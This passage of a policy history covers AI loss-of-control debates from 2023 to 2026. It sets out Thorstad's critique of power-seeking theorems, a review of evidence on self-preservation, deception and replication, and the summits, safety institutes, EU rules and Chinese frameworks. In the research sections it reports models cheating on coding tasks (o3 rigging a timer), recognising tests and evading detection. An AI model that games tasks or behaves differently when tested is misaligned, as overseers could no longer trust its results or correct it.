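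None of the companies scored above 25% on the central promise, which was to define how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an outsider could not tell when a model had exceeded the limit. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards. Plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to be done. Stelling and colleagues graded only the documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

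The frameworks have gained some legal force since Seoul. A code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires its signatories to submit one, and California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. These rules could also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

### Does a capable system seek power?

In June 2026, David Thorstad, the philosopher who had also examined the shutdown experiments, challenged the theory behind the worry. He argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) that the theory's defenders move between three claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. A stronger claim is that capable agents will probably seek power. The argument for existential risk needs the strongest claim, that they will seek enough power to disempower humanity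 permanently. Money would help most people get what they want, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce misaligned goals and that developers may miss them. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not a threat. None of the known examples of misalignment comes close to a system that would sacrifice humanity for its goal, and many involve very simple systems. Language models also have some grasp of morality. Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

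Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect by acting optimally from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only the future. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much later rewards count. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

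Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of distributing rewards among states. Suppose a far-sighted agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to stay. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to shutdown and the two places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the places in the room gets it in the other four, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

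Thorstad disputes the conclusions drawn from the proof, not the proof itself. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and an agent could want more options in order to save whales. The result also depends on how people describe the choices. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, the same counting of states would favour going there and staying forever. A clever agent would presumably see that entering Dreamland amounts to being switched off, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

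The deeper objection is that developers don't draw an AI's values at random. A decent person who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make any crime more likely. The likelihood of harm depends on how training shapes values, which Turner and colleagues did not model. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered trained agents in a 2023 follow-up. Thorstad expects many of the same objections to apply to later theorems but does not analyze theirs in detail.

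This is a strong case against treating the theorems as proof of danger. The argument from GPT-4o's good answer is weaker, because a model can correctly describe what people want without acting on it. OpenAI's o3 correctly told METR what the user wanted, even though it had cheated. Still, rigging a timer is very far from disempowering humanity, and nobody has shown how a system would get from one to the other.

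Thorstad cites Sunak's summit as a sign of policy interest that the argument has yet to justify. But governments can reasonably prepare for a danger without proof that it is likely, and Bengio and colleagues claim only that loss of control could happen. Thorstad's critique also does not address the other routes to loss of control, such as a person directing a system to escape or a society slowly ceasing to supervise its machines.

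### How good are the experiments?

The EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not the loss is hard to reverse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether the experimental evidence is good enough to support such an assessment.

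They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that a system might need to escape control. These properties largely overlap with the seven in Bengio's report. Three of the researchers independently rated each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on three questions: whether it measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote.

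One "insufficient" rating made a study's finding "speculative". Mostly doubtful ratings made it "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if it pointed the other way. A finding needed at least two "reasonable" ratings to count as highly plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the verdicts for each property.

Six properties were rated weakly plausible: agency, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception, and goal misgeneralisation, which means learning the wrong goal from training. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible.

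Readers of a briefing note are likely to misread "weakly plausible" as "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues use the phrase to grade the quality and direction of the evidence, and they give no probability. A risk could be very likely and still count as weakly plausible if the experiments were poor. The researchers also do not combine the eight properties into an estimate for loss of control as a whole, because nobody knows how the properties interact.

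The three raters found no strong evidence that any of the eight properties is present. Their finding is more credible because all three, including Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this danger. They also chose studies partly by how influential each was, which probably favoured striking results.

The choice of studies caused problems, though, because the only one they assessed for goal misgeneralisation may not show it, as they admit. The coin-seeking agent, a much clearer case, was not among the 19, perhaps because it was not a general-purpose system. The ratings also depend on strictness, since a harsher judge would have rated most of the properties speculative and a more generous one would have rated agency and deception highly plausible.

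Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. Eight months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models now regularly identify tests as tests. The difference is partly one of definition, because Uuk and colleagues wanted to know whether a model has real knowledge of itself or has merely memorised public test questions. Either is a problem for someone trying to find out how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. The models in the review also dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and the British institute's December 2026 finding that misbehaviour was becoming harder to detect suggests that the verdict is already out of date.

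Newer work has also weakened their doubts about reward hacking. They considered it unconfirmed that models would cheat under natural conditions, but METR and Gui have both since found models cheating on ordinary programming tasks, with no instruction to win at all costs.

Uuk and colleagues want regulators to keep investing in better tests, without panic and without taking resources from risks that have firmer evidence. Governments already differ on how they treat loss of control. South Korea's institute includes it in its mandate, while the American one focuses mainly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

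However, better tests may never settle the question. None of the 19 studies was rated "reasonable" on whether its results would hold in the real world, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that any responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could be. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would have to give it a real chance to do so.

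## From safety to security and competition, late 2024 to 2025

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, in time for a summit of world leaders in Paris the next month. By then many of those leaders had other priorities. On 20 January, Donald Trump returned to office and cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which ended companies' duty to report on models that might evade human control. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at an apparently much lower cost. Britain's new Labour government had just published a plan for using AI to raise economic growth.

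### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the "AI Action Summit" on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Bletchley meeting had been called the "AI Safety Summit", but the agenda now included jobs, culture, energy and public services. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, who had read the extinction statement to the European Parliament in 2023, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI across Europe.

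The leaders' statement was about making AI inclusive and sustainable. In it, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised further work on information integrity and transparency. They did not repeat the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" or mention alignment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

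According to the Law Gazette, sixty national governments, including China's, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused, "apparently for contrary reasons". The Americans gave no official explanation. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he couldn't work out exactly what the British government disagreed with.

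The government never made this much clearer. When a member of the House of Lords asked about it five months later, the minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the spokesperson's explanation almost word for word. Downing Street denied a link with the American refusal, and also said that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). Ministers did not say whether they had wanted the statement to say more about loss of control. Britain had started the series of summits, and Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) criticised it for not signing.

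### What Vance meant by safety

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His four points were that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it would create jobs. His most quoted line, which The Spectator put at the top of its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, was that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

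Vance did add that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) noted this caveat, but most coverage didn't. He never mentioned that people might lose control of AI, and instead addressed the fear that it would replace workers. The Senate's discussion with Sam Altman in 2023 had similarly drifted from extinction to employment. When Vance discussed keeping people safe, he used the internet as his example, contrasting protecting a child from a predator with stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation.

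So Vance was largely rejecting a different kind of safety from the one in Bengio's report. Kamala Harris had argued in 2023 that AI safety should cover the full spectrum of harm, including disinformation. This broader meaning made the term acceptable to more people, but it probably also made the whole subject easier to discard for a government that saw work on disinformation as censorship.

The older concern did come up in Paris, where Pierre Vandier, the French admiral in charge of modernising NATO's forces, warned that people risked losing "control of everything" unless they eventually learned how to control AI (Lincoln Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025)).

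### Britain renames its institute

Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Its mandate narrowed. Sunak had wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

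In that announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but the surrounding text called the change a "reset". Every risk the announcement named was a form of misuse, so readers would not have learned from it that the institute also worked on loss of control.

Kyle was more forthcoming ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. His message to the press had been about crime and national security, but the letter gave the committee that scrutinised his department a fair one-sentence account of the technical concern. Citing Bengio's report, Kyle (2025) wrote that the government had to consider risks that came "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore them".

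The institute's staff and research suggest that the letter was the better guide. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. The institute reported about 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 after the renaming. It kept studying whether models could copy themselves across the internet, and that study included Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was released on the day Kyle wrote his letter. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Little changed except the name for people worried about loss of control, though those who had hoped the institute would investigate biased software did lose something.

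### A fund for alignment research

The best evidence for this is the Alignment Project, which the institute launched on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. It offered researchers up to £1 million each, and Amazon's cloud business added £5 million in computing credits. The Canadian institute, Anthropic and several research funders joined as partners, and Bengio sat on the advisory board with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Irving explained the project's purpose in Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), saying that misaligned, highly capable systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

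Kyle had not mentioned alignment in his February announcement, but he now said it was "at the heart" of what the institute had been doing "since day one" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project*).

By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million for some 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft had also joined. Ministers' description of the work had softened again. On the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute warns of future systems that "we cannot fully understand or control". The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended" and presents it as a way to build public trust in a technology that is improving services and creating jobs. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the warning explains why a security institute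 would pay for the research.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the money a meaningful addition to what philanthropists were already spending. But about a fifth of it came from OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, which is awkward even if OpenAI has no say in the results. The grants also do not oblige any company to use the findings or wait for them. Irving himself said that progress on alignment was too slow for the pace of AI development.

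### The American institute and the network

Washington made a deeper change on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

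CAISI kept the job of testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI with adversaries' AI and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last task could conflict with its testing role, since its findings might sometimes support regulation.

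Focusing on "demonstrable" risks makes sense for misuse, but nobody can safely demonstrate a loss of control in advance. A body that studies only what it can demonstrate will therefore tend to leave this risk out, whatever its staff think of it. The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only as something adversaries might have built into their AI systems. It does not mention that an American model might acquire such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

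Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". There is some evidence for both views. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February, but its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived, and both companies described joint testing with the renamed institute, CAISI, that September. Its tests in late 2024 had already concentrated on biology, cyberattacks and software, so there was little work on loss of control to cut, but the institute no longer had a mandate broad enough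 to add any.

The institutes' international network was the last to drop the word "safety". Its *Mission Statement* (2024), adopted in San Francisco that November, uses "AI safety" in almost every paragraph and commits the network to helping governments understand the risks of advanced systems. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects "evolving priorities". All ten members stayed, including the United States, and Britain became the coordinator.

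The old mission statement had not mentioned loss of control either, only "potential global risks". After the change, members agreed that testers should state their objectives, report uncertainty and let others reproduce their results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they left open whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm. Leaving this open is reasonable because the network also discusses ordinary performance tests, but it is a bit surprising given that the network was founded to understand risks.

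### What the American plan kept

In July the Trump administration set out its whole policy in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this with the space race. It quotes Vance's Paris speech and calls Biden's measures "dangerous". Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as allowing industry to move as fast as it liked. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) objected that it overlooked the systems most likely to be hard to understand. The plan's introduction does promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", but gives no example.

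Yet one of its 30 headings is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and robustness is a model's ability to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Because developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, they find it hard to predict what it will do, which makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on all three subjects, and for an event where academics would test systems for "use control" and other properties.

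This is closer to the research than the Paris statement was, and at least as frank as the Bletchley Declaration. But the plan treats poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to using it in defence, whereas safety researchers treat it as a reason to doubt that people could stop a capable system with the wrong aims. The plan uses the term "AI control" without defining it, and an official could easily read it as ordinary reliability. Some safety researchers use it to mean preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it.

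*Seven key features of Trump's AI plan*, published by ARI, which had welcomed CAISI, places this investment "at the heart" of the plan. That overstates its prominence, since it is only one of 30 headings. Much of the research would be the same whatever the government's reason for funding it. But the reason does affect the case for testing before deployment, or for not deploying at all, because a military that fears falling behind may accept a system it only partly understands.

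### Four reasons, and the replies to them

Ministers and officials in London mostly gave growth as their reason for the shift, while those in Washington mostly cited rivalry with China. Wanting growth is not much of a reason to do less work on safety. Kyle's letter said that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities without mitigating its risks, and his press release said that a stronger institute would increase public confidence. A government that believes this has a reason to talk less about safety and spend more on it, which is roughly what Britain did.

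The argument about competition with China is harder to answer. A country that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival that takes fewer precautions, and after R1 China seemed close behind. The usual reply, that a misaligned system would be no safer if it were built in America, is true but doesn't settle what a president should do if China carries on regardless. An agreement would help only if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the tools for checking were still under development.

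R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* offered a thoughtful defense of the dislike of regulation, praising Vance for rejecting rules that make innovators prove their products harmless first. Vance also suspected that large companies wanted safety rules to keep out small ones, as some critics on the left had in 2023. But these objections do not explain the refusal to sign the Paris statement very well, because it imposed no duties on anyone. The administration seems to have objected to the direction such texts were taking. In its action plan, it complained that the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others had produced too many burdensome rules and "vague 'codes of conduct'".

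The last reason was that the warnings had not come true. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and one of the plan's three signatories, wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that their proponents had predicted one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the rest behind, but several companies were instead closely matched. He was right about the competition. But many researchers who worried about loss of control had never predicted that one model would pull far ahead, and close competition does not make any company's systems better aligned. It may also give developers less time to check them. The abilities of AI agents kept growing quickly through 2026, so two and a half years without a catastrophe was a short record to rely on.

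### Loss of control in European law

The EU moved in the opposite direction, without much publicity. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, has an introductory passage on risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The passage repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which diplomats had softened until 28 countries could accept it. The Act is binding, but such introductory passages only explain the law and create no duties.

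The code of practice for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025, made the AI Act's requirements more specific. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, with Nitarshan Rajkumar, who in 2023 had been the only frontier AI researcher in Britain's science department, as a vice-chair. The code makes developers of the most powerful models assess the risks of loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They have to test for each, decide by criteria set in advance whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office.

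Signing the code was voluntary, but it was the simplest way for companies to show that they were meeting their binding duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. One weakness of the code, shared with the Seoul commitments, is that companies largely choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission also could not fine anyone until August 2026. Even so, the EU had gone further than any other major jurisdiction in making companies examine whether people might lose control of their models, and it did so thirteen days before the American plan.

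### The Security Council returns to the subject

The United States had convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, a month before Biden left office, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. One of the two outside experts was Yann LeCun of Meta, who has long argued that machines cleverer than people can be built to stay under human control. The Council heard from LeCun, a leading sceptic, before it heard from Bengio.

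Bengio spoke at the Security Council's third meeting on AI, chaired by President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea on 24 September 2025. His account of the concern, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), was fuller than the one the Council heard in 2023. He said AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five or perhaps ten years, and that companies' use of AI in their own research could speed this up. He said scientists still did not know how to build systems that would reliably follow instructions. If AI's abilities kept growing without such guarantees, it could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He asked governments to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small".

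His examples were weaker than his argument. To show that the problem already existed, he cited chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises, deepfakes, and research on why models invent facts. Only the first example fits, because deepfakes are a form of misuse and inventing facts is an ordinary malfunction. He also did not explain why a misaligned system would resist correction, so the delegates had to accept the most disputed step in his argument without an explanation.

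Lee took up the idea in his own speech but changed it, saying that if AI "were to escape human control", the result would be rampant disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. Those are mostly things people do with AI that is working as they want. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that superintelligence was "on the horizon, able to operate, coordinate and act on our behalf". Britain had avoided such language at the 2023 meeting, so his speech was closer to the research, but by saying "on our behalf" he assumed that alignment would be solved. The dangers he listed were weapons, disinformation and miscalculation in war.

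António Guterres also wanted human control, chiefly over the use of force and nuclear weapons. The United States opposed centralised global control of AI and warned that overregulation could stifle innovation, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Before the debate, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that members broadly agreed on the dangers of misuse but disagreed about whether the Council was the right place to deal with them. A year later, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* judged that the Council was aware of AI's risks but "institutionally unwired" to act on them, partly because it had no regular access to technical experts.

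### Red lines and a ban

Two days before Bengio's speech, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" that AI must never cross. They wanted governments to agree on these, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Governments would decide where the lines should go, though the organisers suggested some, including bans on systems that copy themselves without human approval and systems that people could not immediately shut down. Leaving this open made the call easier to sign, as it had with the extinction statement, but this time the signatories had at least asked for a specific kind of agreement by a set date.

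On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. The support of both Bannon and Rice suggests that the concern had not become partisan even as governments lost interest. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one.

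The conditions for lifting the ban would be hard to meet. AI researchers disagree widely, and it is hard to see how they could reach a consensus on the safety of a machine nobody has built. The institute could reply that the lack of consensus is a good reason not to build it. Enforcing the ban would also require deciding when ordinary research had become an attempt to build superintelligence, and inspecting laboratories in countries that did not want inspectors. No major government had adopted the proposal by the end of the year.

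## China and developing countries, 2017 to 2026

No ban on superintelligence could work without China, and Chinese leaders already officially shared the concern about control. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan was mostly about research and industry, but it also directed officials to keep AI's development "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Xi Jinping used the same three words in a speech in July 2026. In between, Chinese officials became much more explicit about AI escaping human control, although English translations can make it hard to tell when they mean this.

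### What "controllable" covers

The 2017 plan predicted that AI would disrupt employment, privacy, law and international relations, and called for ways to test it. It did not describe how people might lose control of a machine. "Controllable" already had other uses in Chinese policy. In the 2010s, officials called computer equipment "secure and controllable" if foreign suppliers could not spy through it or cut off its supply. A contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by the Stanford-based forum DigiChina, points out that "control" can also refer to political control.

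The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, so translators have to choose. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, call one set of Chinese rules for generative AI "Security Requirements". The English version of a later national standard on the same subject, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), uses "Basic Safety Requirements". An English reader could easily take the different wording for a change of policy.

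"Loss of control" (失控) is no more precise. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, found that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. In general use it can mean that a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. The first sense would cover a lift that stops at the wrong floor, and is about as broad as the definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill.

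The 2024 rules that Wasil and Durgin quote covered several kinds of risk. They listed content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as a main security risk. They only told companies to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but required them to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

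### The initiative and the two frameworks

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before a Chinese delegation went to Bletchley. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a state research academy's report on managing AI risk, recounts that the initiative called for improvements in AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. This was the 2017 list with one addition. The initiative also said that AI must always remain under human control, a phrase Xi has repeated since. It asked for tests graded by risk, an international institution within the UN framework, and open sharing of AI technology so that no country fell behind. Chinese leaders have called for both control of AI and access to it in nearly every major text since.

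The details came from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and had issued the rules for generative AI. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published that September, sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and indirect effects on society. The indirect effects included the possibility that a future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Apart from the self-awareness, this description is much closer to the research on instrumental convergence than the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control" is.

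Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 15 September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) report that a new appendix of principles puts human control first. Under these principles, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into policy. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival.

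The drafters still used "loss of control" loosely. They applied it to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain this knowledge through AI. That is misuse, and their proposed remedy, keeping such material out of training data, does not address a model's aims.

A one-click switch is a sensible precaution for a system in one company's data centre. It does little to stop a system that has learned to avoid interruption, the problem DeepMind and Oxford researchers were working on in 2016. It also can't stop downloaded copies of a model, and Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models. TC260's drafters accepted that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Their answer, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying, was to strengthen the assessment of security flaws.

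Neither framework is binding, and the second covers nearly thirty risks. The control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. But within four months of the first framework, TC260 issued a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

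Sheehan and Singer think both versions were aimed mainly at a domestic audience, partly because the regulator released version 2.0 during a national cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later. Both versions also came with an official English translation, so Chinese officials may have wanted to impress foreigners too. A mainly domestic audience is fairly good evidence that the worry is sincere, but weaker evidence that it will outweigh growth. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to development, in both words and actions.

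### Li and Xi in Shanghai

China's leaders have used the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July, to address other governments. In 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. According to Geopolitechs (2025), he suggested making AI accessible to all, innovating together and governing together. The conference also released an action plan, reproduced in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes AI as an "international public good".

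A year later the organisation existed, and Xi attended the conference in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). Near the start of his speech, he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English version). One of his four proposals was about risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always be under human control.

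In the same passage he asked countries to oppose both stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. He did not name the United States, but its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the obvious target. The Chinese text uses the same word, 安全, for national security and for keeping AI under control, so the complaint about trade and the warning about the technology are harder to tell apart than in English.

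Towards the end of the Chinese text, Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve measures "to prevent loss of control" (防范失控). Like Sunak at the Royal Society, he did not explain how control might be lost. He called for monitoring and emergency systems that few poorer countries could afford. He was far more specific in the promises that ministers from those countries could take home: China would provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, cooperation centres for regional groups including the African Union, and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

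### The scientists' dialogues

Chinese and Western scientists had meanwhile agreed on much stronger language than their governments had. In October 2023 a small group met in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Bengio and Stuart Russell took part, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who like Bengio has won the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua.

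Their first statement called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. It also proposed red lines and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them, "including all copies". In Beijing the following March, they warned that misuse and loss of control could each lead to catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". One red line they suggested there was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Eighteen months later, at the UN, more than 200 prominent people asked governments for similar limits.

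Similar fears appear in other Chinese writing. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found computer scientists at Peking University who thought an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) would be catastrophic by default. In 2020 Fang Binxing, best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, warned of machines that harm people to protect their own "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their work shows that influential Chinese experts hold such views, but not how many do.

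It is also hard to prove that the dialogues changed Chinese policy, though their ideas could have reached it through the universities and leading laboratories that helped write the second framework. The scientists could speak more freely than diplomats, but they could not commit their governments to shutting anything down.

### What Washington and Beijing told each other

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and hard to check. It addressed the danger that people might hand the decision to a machine, but not the danger that a machine might try to take control. Still, it was the first limit on AI that both leaders had accepted.

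Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. He left the dispute over chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

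Xi came to Washington that week for a state visit. He told Trump that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the end of the visit they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

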